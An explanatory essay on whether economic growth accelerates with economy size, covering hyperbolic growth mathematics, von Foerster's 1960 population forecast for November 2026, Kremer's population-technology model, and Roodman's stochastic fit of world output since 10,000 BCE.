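# Does economic growth feed on itself? The singularity hypothesis and long-run growth rates

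## Steady, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

For nearly all of the past ten thousand years, economic growth was too slow for anyone to notice, and world output took centuries or millennia to double. It now doubles in about twenty years. Economists and philosophers disagree about what this history implies. Some hold that growth feeds on itself because a larger economy supports more people, machines and research, which make it grow faster still. On this view, growth far above today's rate would continue an old pattern. Others answer that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady pace since the late nineteenth century, and that this pace is the better guide. The singularity hypothesis is related to the first view but bolder. Its defenders expect some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, to grow at an ever-rising rate until it causes a break in human history.

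Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between a high growth rate and a rising one, which the everyday phrase "rapid growth" blurs. A few measures and one equation are enough to distinguish them.

### Measuring output and its growth

A country's output is the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product, or GWP, is the total for all countries. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the American funder Open Philanthropy, puts GWP at about $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Output per person is output divided by population. Economists use it more or less interchangeably with average income, since whatever a buyer spends on output is income to somebody else. "Frontier" income per person is the figure for the countries with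 the most advanced technology and highest incomes, in practice usually the United States.

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 3% doubles in about 23. The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. If population rises by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, total output rises by about 3%.

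Growth economists usually trace output to three inputs. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of things people have made in order to make other things, such as factories, tractors and computers. Technology, in this literature, means knowledge. Roodman's example is the know-how to make a smartphone, not the phone itself. So an economy can grow by adding workers or machines, but it can also grow if people find ways to get more from the ones they have.

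Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also written for Open Philanthropy, compares two records of growth. Frontier income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The growth rate of world output, by contrast, has risen over the long run. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the doubling time fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. The first tenfold rise in the rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred. The early figures are rough reconstructions, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on them.

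These records can both be correct, because world output also grows when population grows and when poorer countries catch up by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. But extending the frontier record to 2100 gives a world much like this one, several times richer, while extending the record of world output gives growth of 30% a year within decades.

### Four kinds of growth

Steady, or exponential, growth has a constant percentage rate, so the economy always takes the same time to double. A graph of the economy's size still curves upwards, because 3% of a larger economy is a larger amount. An economy of $100 trillion growing at 3% a year adds $3 trillion in a year. About 23 years later it is twice as large and adds $6 trillion a year. People who look at the yearly additions therefore say that such growth is accelerating.

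In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of forecasts about machine intelligence, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute from relative growth. A rise from 1 unit to 2 is the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3, but the same relative growth as a rise from 2 to 4. Economists' growth rates are relative, and by that measure exponential growth does not accelerate. It can also be slower than people often assume. Thorstad points out that something growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, and even something that doubles every two years takes 20.

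Accelerated growth is growth that has moved to a higher percentage rate and may then stay there. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek treat the Industrial Revolution as a step change of this kind, a permanent increase in the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2% a year.

Accelerating growth, also called super-exponential growth, has a percentage rate that keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme form in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

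Fast growth is not the same as accelerating growth. China's output grew at roughly 10% a year in the 2000s, and then the rate fell. The growth rate of world output rose tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1400 but reached only 0.3% a year, enough to enlarge the economy by about a sixth over a fifty-year life. A forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will lift growth from 3% to 10% is a forecast of accelerated growth. If the rate then stays at 10%, the economy keeps doubling about every seven years, and nothing in the forecast supports a further rise to 20% or 50%.

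Forecasters define their thresholds by how fast the economy grows. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 20%, the world economy would double in just under four years and grow about sixfold in a decade. At 30%, it would double in a little over two and a half years and grow about fourteenfold in a decade. An economy that jumped to 31% growth and stayed there would count as explosive on Davidson's definition even though its growth was steady.

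### An equation for growth that depends on size

One equation covers steady growth, hyperbolic growth and growth that slows down. Let Y be output and t be time in years. Then

dY/dt = cY^(1+B)

The left-hand side is the yearly gain in output. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, cY^B. The constant c sets the general pace of growth, and the exponent B determines how the growth rate changes with the size of the economy. Doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy expands. If B is negative, the rate falls, and at B = −1 output gains the same amount every year.

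For any B other than zero the equation has the solution

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − cBt)^(−1/B)

where Y₀ is output at the start. Suppose B is positive. The bracket then begins as a positive number and shrinks by the same amount each year. Because the power outside it is negative, a smaller bracket means a larger output, and when the bracket reaches zero, output is infinite. That happens after Y₀^(−B)/(cB) years. Since cY₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the expression simplifies to something anyone can work out on paper:

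years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Suppose the world economy is growing at 3% a year and B is 0.55. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, obtains this estimate, with a standard error of 0.05, by fitting a version of the equation with random shocks to a GWP series that begins in 10,000 BCE. The time left is then 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. When growth reaches 30%, Davidson's threshold, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.30), or about 6 years. The economy therefore crosses the threshold after roughly 55 years, when it is about 66 times its original size. Had growth stayed at 3%, output would have risen only about sixfold over the whole 61 years.

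In this example the economy becomes infinite after 61 years without ever making an infinite jump, because each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9. Intervals that shrink in this proportion add up to a finite total even when there are infinitely many of them, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years.

With B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so output rises faster. Growth reaches 30% after 30 years, when output is ten times its starting level, and output becomes infinite after 33 years. With B = 0, the growth rate stays at 3% and output never becomes infinite. The table gives the growth rate and the size of the economy (as a multiple of its starting size) in each case.

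| Years from the start | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3%; 1 | 3%; 1 | 3%; 1 |
| 10 | 3%; 1.3 | 3.6%; 1.4 | 4.3%; 1.4 |
| 20 | 3%; 1.8 | 4.5%; 2.1 | 7.5%; 2.5 |
| 30 | 3%; 2.5 | 5.9%; 3.5 | 30%; 10 |
| 40 | 3%; 3.3 | 8.8%; 7.1 | infinite since year 33 |
| 50 | 3%; 4.5 | 17%; 24 | |
| 55 | 3%; 5.2 | 32%; 76 | |
| 60 | 3%; 6.0 | 300%; 4,300 | |

For two decades the columns for B = 0 and B = 0.55 are close enough that ordinary recessions and booms could hide the difference. Most of the divergence comes in the last ten years or so. Because hyperbolic growth looks unremarkable for most of its course, calm recent figures are weak evidence against it and no evidence for it.

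The date is moderately sensitive to B. Raising or lowering B by one standard error from Roodman's estimate changes the wait from 61 years to about 56 or 67. Any positive B eventually leads to infinity, but a small one can take centuries. With B = 0.05 and growth at 3%, the wait is 667 years.

A quick check also shows that the example fails. The time left before output becomes infinite depends only on B and the current growth rate. By Davidson's figures, world growth first passed 3% shortly after 1900, so a forecaster using B = 0.55 at the time would have predicted infinite output in the 1960s. World growth is still about 3%. However well the equation fits earlier millennia, it cannot describe the twentieth century with these values unless there are large disturbances.

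When growth is accelerating, the doubling time calculated from today's rate is longer than the next doubling will actually take (23 years against 19 in the example). This difference can noticeably change a forecast. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to AI software that speeds up its own development. With an exponent of 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If they assume instead that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 19 months. They present these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

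### Growth without limit and infinity at a date

Growth can speed up for ever without being hyperbolic. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in the production of goods. Output is then simply technology times capital, Y = AK, and the growth rate of output is

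g + sA − δ

where g is the rate of technological progress, s the share of output that people invest and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Nothing limits A, so nothing limits the growth rate. To put illustrative numbers on it, let technology improve by 2% a year, let capital wear out at 5%, and let sA start at 6%. Growth begins at 2 + 6 − 5 = 3%. After 35 years A has doubled, sA is 12%, and growth is 9%. After 70 years growth is about 21%, and it passes 30% after about 85. It will pass any other figure too, given time, yet no date exists on which output is infinite.

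In their simplest example of Type II growth, AI replaces all the people who do research. The stock of ideas, A, can then follow dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where φ measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. This is the equation of the previous section with c = 1 and φ in place of B. A reaches infinity after 1/(φA₀^φ) years if φ is positive, and never does otherwise. The mathematical difference between Type I and Type II growth is sharp, but the practical difference may not be. For about the first 45 years, the Type I economy in the example above grows faster than the hyperbolic economy with B = 0.55, although only the hyperbolic one ever becomes infinite.

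A small change in assumptions can also turn one kind of explosion into the other. The hyperbolic equation assumes that each gain can be used immediately to produce the next. Roodman objects that real innovations take time to adopt, and that time lags rule out infinities. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their models of self-improving software, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use, however short, prevents the infinity. In the version without random shocks, the growth rate instead rises exponentially, which is a Type I explosion.

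The objection that nothing real can be infinite is correct, but it rules out only the final stretch of a Type II curve. It does not rule out growth passing 20% or 30% and staying there long enough to transform the economy, which is the possibility most forecasters care about. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that writers who name a year for the singularity often don't say whether they mean the start of a new regime of rising growth or a literal infinity. They read the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting an infinity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose date is about 2045, as predicting the start of such a regime.

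### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew mostly through population growth. Population is therefore a fair stand-in for output over most of history, and researchers first noticed how well the hyperbolic equation fits history by studying population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used the equation in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, to forecast that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

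Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, and estimated that power from the data.

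The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any estimate that seemed merely to repeat another and chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. The exponent B was almost exactly 1 (they report its inverse, 0.990 ± 0.009), so a population twice as large grew at twice the rate. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

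Von Foerster and his co-authors chose the exact day as a joke, from a range of eleven years. It was a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, according to a 2020 profile of him in UIAA's alumni magazine, *Ingenious*. Their argument was more serious. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They reasoned that food would keep up with population, as it had for a hundred generations, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." The prediction depended on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, a condition they stated in the line under the title.

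The growth rate of world population did not keep rising as von Foerster's curve required. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), places the peak in the early 1960s. Either date is within a decade of von Foerster's article. The forecast still looked good for a generation, because actual growth in 1968 was above the fitted curve's rate of about 1.7%. The historian Alan MacEachern, in the same report, says the curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts through the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell behind it from about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found population ahead of the curve in 1994. By then the curve required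 growth of about 3% a year, and the actual rate had been falling for a quarter of a century.

The formula and the actual population then diverged quickly. The formula gives 11 billion people for 2010 and 179 billion for November 2025, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion. The 8.3 billion figure comes from *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, an article on the entertainment site TVOvermind, but it is consistent with the United Nations projection of a peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, which the Hungarian news site Origo reports in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

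The forecast failed because a larger, more capable population stopped leading to faster population growth. Origo explains that better medicine, hygiene and food production had raised growth by keeping more children alive, not because parents chose to have more. As mortality fell, families had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. The global birth rate is now about half its level in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed halving the birth rate as the cure, but they thought it would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat" and expected to be extraordinarily difficult to build.

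The fitted curve had a 7% error over two thousand years of data and would have forecast well in Napoleon's time, yet the pattern broke within a decade of publication. Von Foerster and colleagues had taken comfort from extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. The extrapolation was that short in calendar years, but the forecast was about doublings. The curve had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and the forecast called for infinitely many more. Thorstad concludes that fast growth often reverts to calmer growth, so anyone who forecasts a long period of acceleration must argue that it will last, as well as show that it has begun.

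The population case also shows that the date at the end of a hyperbola is the latest moment at which the equation could still hold, not an estimate of when something will happen. The equation may fail long before that date, as the population equation did by more than half a century. No one can tell from the curve whether it will fail at twice the present level or at a thousand times that level.

The episode is weaker evidence against extrapolating accelerating growth in general. The hyperbola described population well up to 1960, and the failed forecast does not change that. If MacEachern is right, the cautious alternative was not safer either, since for two decades most demographers did worse than a formula that predicts an infinite population. Assuming a steady growth rate is also extrapolation, and it needs its own justification. The forecast was also about population rather than output.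 Growth in world output, as Roodman observes, has slowed much less than population growth since 1960, because in most of the world women now have fewer children while material living standards have kept rising.

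## The argument that growth feeds on itself

Von Foerster and his co-authors showed that larger populations had grown faster, but offered little explanation beyond people's ability to cooperate against nature. Economists later worked out a mechanism. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output supported more people, who had more ideas. The same mechanism would make total output grow faster as the economy expands, which is a theoretical reason to expect growth to speed up again.

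The argument has five premises:

1. Ideas are non-rival: any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up.
2. More people, or more research effort, produce more ideas.
3. More ideas raise output.
4. More output leads to more people or more research effort.
5. Ideas do not become harder to find too quickly as people find more of them.

If all five hold, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Past growth rates, measured when the economy was smaller, then understate future growth.

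Premises 2, 3 and 4 form a loop, but a loop alone does not make growth accelerate. Savings in a bank earn interest on interest, yet the balance grows at a steady rate. Whether growth accelerates depends on premises 1 and 5.

### Why ideas differ from machines

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, contrasts the ability to add, which is rival, with the design of a product, which is not. Someone who can add can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design may cost a great deal to create, but copying it costs almost nothing, and every factory in the world can use it at once. It also remains usable after its inventor dies, whereas a person's skill is lost at death.

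Patents, secrecy or encryption can keep others from using a non-rival design, and the firms in Romer's model invest in research because such protection lets them profit from it. The design would still work just as well if everyone had it. In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once someone had worked out the proportions, the recipe could save any number of children.

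Romer's replication argument applies this property to growth. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 disks a year. To double its output, it can build an identical factory and hire another 100 workers, without designing the disk again. Now suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would have doubled every input and tripled the total storage it produces.

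In symbols, let A stand for ideas and X for all the rival inputs together. Then

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

The first line is the replication argument, and the second follows if better ideas are useful at all. Economists call the second line increasing returns. It supports premises 1 and 3 and explains why the total stock of ideas matters, rather than the number of ideas per person. Jones gives the example of a new computer, which makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers.

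These are the least controversial steps in the argument, but they need two qualifications. First, people can forget ideas, as they did the Roman recipe for concrete. Second, X has to include every rival input, including land. A firm can buy more land for a second factory, but the world can't double its land. Increasing returns for the world economy therefore depend on ideas making up for the fixed supply of land.

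### Inputs that grow when output grows

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new machines. Population was accumulable when food was scarce, since a larger harvest kept more people alive. Technology was also accumulable then, because the extra people had ideas. Land is only slightly accumulable, if at all.

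A simplified economy shows why the returns to these inputs matter. Suppose output is Z^r, where Z is the whole bundle of accumulable inputs, and people reinvest a fixed share s of output. Z then grows at the rate sZ^(r−1), which is the earlier growth equation with r−1 in place of B.

Growth accelerates when the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns, meaning that r is greater than 1. If r is 1, doubling the inputs doubles both output and reinvestment, so growth is steady. If r is 0.5, doubling the inputs raises output by only 41%, and the inputs' growth rate falls by 29%. If r is 1.5, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.8 and raises the inputs' growth rate by 41%.

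The argument therefore depends heavily on which inputs count as accumulable. Suppose output is technology multiplied by capital, labour and land, with exponents of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, because there are soon more machines than workers to run them. Doubling capital and labour raises it by 87%, still less than double because land is fixed. Doubling technology as well multiplies output by 3.7. Davidson found that most papers projecting world output to 2100 take both population and technology from outside the model. Capital is then the only accumulable input, so growth in these models cannot accelerate on its own.

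The last figure overstates the feedback, however, because an economy can double its machines by building more of the same ones, but it needs new ideas to double its knowledge. Premise 5 concerns this difference, and an explicit model shows how much it matters.

### Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known version of the argument. He adapted it from a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which combined Malthus's theory of population with a theory of invention. Kremer's simple model has three equations.

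The first describes production. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = Ap^α T^(1−α)

The exponent 1−α is land's share of output, the part that would go to landowners if they charged the market rent. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as population grows because each person has less land to work.

The second equation is Malthus's. Population rises when income is above a certain level, ȳ, and falls when income is below it. For now, Kremer lets this adjustment happen instantly. Income therefore always equals ȳ, and population is as large as technology allows:

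p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share is one third, the exponent is 3, so when technology doubles, the land can support eight times as many people. A 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

The third equation describes invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use each invention, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors:

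(dA/dt)/A = gp

Here g is research productivity per person. Putting the last two equations together gives

(dp/dt)/p = (g/(1−α)) × p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, the value von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve. In Kremer's main regressions the constant g/(1−α) is about 0.5% a year per billion people, so a population of 100 million grows by about 0.05% a year.

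Lee's model relied on a different cause of invention. He followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have weakened the incentive to innovate, whereas over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. In Lee's model, the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of population, a much weaker response than in Kremer's. According to Jones, the growth rate of technology then increases exponentially over time, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call a Type I explosion. So the feedback can accelerate growth without technology becoming infinite in finite time, depending on how strongly invention responds to population.

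### How quickly ideas can become harder to find

Kremer's third equation contains a strong assumption, that a given number of people can always raise technology by the same percentage. Following early work by Charles Jones, he also considers a more general version, the idea production function:

dA/dt = gp^λ A^φ

The exponent λ measures the effect of the number of researchers. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they learn from each other or specialise, as people do in cities. The exponent φ measures the effect of existing knowledge. If φ is 1, a 1% improvement is always equally hard to find. If φ is 0, each researcher adds a constant amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, the amount each researcher adds also shrinks as technology improves.

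Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, gp^λ A^(φ−1). In the Malthusian world A is proportional to p^(1−α), so it can be replaced in the formula. The growth rate of technology, and with it the growth rate of population, is then proportional to

p^(λ − (1−φ)(1−α))

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, that is, if

λ > (1−φ)(1−α)

The exponent is the B of the hyperbolic equation. Suppose λ is 1 and population doubles, so that there are twice as many potential inventors. Population could double only because technology had improved, by 26% if the land share is one third. If 1−φ is 3, that improvement makes the next 1% gain twice as hard to find (1.26 cubed is 2), which offsets the doubling of inventors and keeps growth steady. If 1−φ is below 3, the difficulty rises by less than the number of inventors and growth accelerates. If it is above 3, growth slows down. The threshold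 is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, which is represented by a λ below 1. With λ at 0.5, growth accelerates only if 1−φ is below 1.5.

The table applies the formula to values from the literature. The last column gives the factor by which the growth rate changes each time population doubles.

| Assumptions | λ | φ | Land's share | Exponent | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
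| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Each inventor adds a constant amount | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Kremer's match to ancient and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimate from US research data | 1 | −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| The same estimate, smaller land share | 1 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.6 |

Kremer obtained the values in the third row by finding the λ and φ that would give both hyperbolic population growth in the past and, in modern rich countries, 2% technological progress with 1% population growth. Davidson derives the estimate of −2.1 from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much more research effort each productivity gain now takes.

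With that estimate and a land share of one third, growth just fails to accelerate. Davidson concludes that these models comfortably predict acceleration for any φ between 0.5 and −2. The table supports him if land's share is well below a third. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work other than farming. Including capital in the model lowers land's share further without changing the form of the condition.

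Garfinkel (2020) raises a related worry in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long informal study of premodern growth. He finds that with more recent data for one key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth, so the result depends on the method of estimation. It is also unclear whether a figure from twentieth-century laboratories applies to people who were improving ploughs. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for the distant past but not firmly established.

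### Do larger populations have more ideas?

The same formula raises a difficulty for premise 2. If growth rates were proportional to population, we could infer from history only that λ − (1−φ)(1−α) is about 1. The historical record would be equally consistent with population having no effect on invention (λ = 0) and φ being about 4. Technological progress would then speed up by itself, and population growth would be only a by-product.

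Kremer uses modern data to rule out a φ as high as 4. Technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which would have multiplied its growth rate by eight if φ were 4. But growth in income per person, which rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, has certainly not passed 3.5% since. So φ is at most 1, and λ must then be roughly 1 or more to fit the past. This assumes that φ has been stable for thousands of years. Kremer admits that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped below 1, but thinks this is less plausible because systematic science should make one discovery more likely to lead to another.

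Kremer's more direct evidence comes from geography. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the smaller Flinders Island nearby. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones started with more people. They should then have invented more and supported denser populations by the time Columbus's voyage restored contact.

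In 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania was fourth and, by Jared Diamond's account, which Kremer follows, lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be 1 in 120.

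Kremer also uses the simple model to predict population densities. He sets the research constant so that the model matches the Old World's density exactly, then calculates the other three densities.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
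| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts similar population densities for Australia and Tasmania, although Australia has more than a hundred times the land. In a hyperbolic process, size makes little difference until near the end, so the model predicts that both regions stayed near their starting density of 0.031. Its prediction for the Americas is about a sixth of the actual density. The constant needed to fit the Old World is also more than six times the one Kremer estimates from world population. He suggests several causes, including an underestimate of the starting population and counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World. With a larger starting population and Africa treated separately, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

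The ranking is evidence, but it is only one ordering of five places, and the odds of 1 in 120 hold only if nothing else that helps technology is correlated with land area. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming. A larger landmass is likely to hold more species, so this explanation predicts much the same ranking as Kremer's. Kremer also has no population counts for 10,000 BCE and infers the numbers from land area, so his test cannot separate the effect of more people from the effect of more land.

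Tasmania is more informative because archaeologists have found bone tools there from earlier times, so Tasmanians once knew how to make them and lost the skill. A shortage of domesticable animals would not explain that loss, but a small population might, because few people would have known each technique and it could disappear when they died. Technology would then still depend on population size, because people have to remember ideas as well as have them. Kremer notes that if knowledge can decay, the model allows several steady states, and a population that is too small can decline to extinction.

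A more general objection is that some of the largest populations have invented little. Romer himself denies that population is the right measure of scale. In his model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning education and training, and an economy with a large population but too little human capital might not grow at all. He cites China and India as countries whose size was no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so a country's wealth depends on how well it uses the world's ideas, not on how many it has produced. Belgium was richer than Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it was better placed to use technology invented elsewhere.

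The other reply addresses the objection that a larger population could produce fewer ideas in total, if crowding makes people poor and poor people invent less. With a land share of one third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Even then, the long-run argument holds, because in Kremer's model population grows in response to better technology, and income does not fall. These replies make premise 2 credible for the world as a whole over long periods, but it remains a poor guide to any single country or century.

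Garfinkel thinks the model probably exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from innovation, though he bases this on what he describes as shallow reading in the history of agriculture. Kremer concedes that some of the earliest growth may have come from people settling new land. A population can grow this way without any new ideas, but only until the land is full.

### Whether output still produces people

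The argument depends most on premise 4, that more output leads to more people or more research effort. Without it, the feedback stops, and growth is steady even if φ is high, as long as φ is below 1.

The premise has good support for most of history. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, observes that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population increased greatly. This is what one would expect if people turned better technology into more people. Then, in less than two centuries, consumption per person rose dramatically, and population growth no longer absorbed the gains.

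In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration had to end eventually. The simple version assumes that population adjusts to technology at once, but real populations take time to grow. As technology improves faster and faster, births fall behind and income slowly rises. If richer parents choose to have fewer children, as they have since the demographic transition, population growth, which drove the acceleration, then declines. Davidson notes another possible limit in a related model by Jones, where raising a child takes a fixed amount of time, which caps the birth rate however rich people become.

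To see what follows, suppose population grows at a constant rate n whatever happens to output. The idea production function then leads in the long run to technological progress at the rate

λn/(1−φ)

This rate stays constant however large the economy becomes. With Kremer's values (λ = 1.2, φ = 0.4) and population growth of 1%, technology improves by 2% a year. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, it improves by 0.3%. As long as φ is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas changes the speed of growth but does not make growth accelerate. Davidson draws the same conclusion from several models, finding that what matters most is whether labour is accumulable.

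Premise 4 also allows output to fund research directly. A richer society can keep its population constant and turn more farmers and clerks into researchers. That can raise growth for a long time, but it cannot accelerate growth indefinitely because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. The feedback argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of the past than as a forecast. Where higher output no longer increases the population, there is no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating as the economy gets larger, unless output can fund research done by something other than people, such as machines.

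## Whether ten thousand years of data show continuous acceleration

If Kremer's model is right, the world's growth rate should have risen gradually with the size of its economy, from the first farms to the twentieth century. Many writers instead think that growth stayed at one slow pace for thousands of years after people took up farming, then rose to a much faster pace around the Industrial Revolution. Both sides accept that the economy grows far faster today than in 5000 BCE. They disagree about the years between, and so about whether today's growth rate is part of a gradual acceleration or a new steady rate.

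### Roodman's curve from 10,000 BCE to 2019

Roodman built his series by multiplying population by output per person. He took population up to 1400 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and from 1500 onwards from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For output per person he began with Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year. He then used Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, world output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a 46,000-fold increase, or about fifteen and a half doublings.

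Roodman then plotted output against the number of years left until 2047, on scales where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on such a graph, and the data lie close to one. He describes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as gentle ripples. The graph makes the theory look a little better than it is, because he chose the end date to suit the curve, and because a growth rate that is wrong by half can look like a small ripple on a scale that spans five powers of ten.

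A smooth curve also leaves no room for plagues and wars, so Roodman added chance. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the one from the earlier growth equation, with s in place of c. The second, δ, is a very small, steady loss, such as when people forget skills. The shock can be good or bad, and its effects last. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers the growth that follows. Roodman estimated the values that make the recorded series most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next. This gave the B of 0.55 used earlier.

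Running the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BCE produces very different histories. In one batch of twenty, one economy explodes to infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. Roodman had hoped that chance would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable, but when the model starts from 2019 output, the probability of never exploding is only about 1 in 10^69. The median year of explosion is then 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

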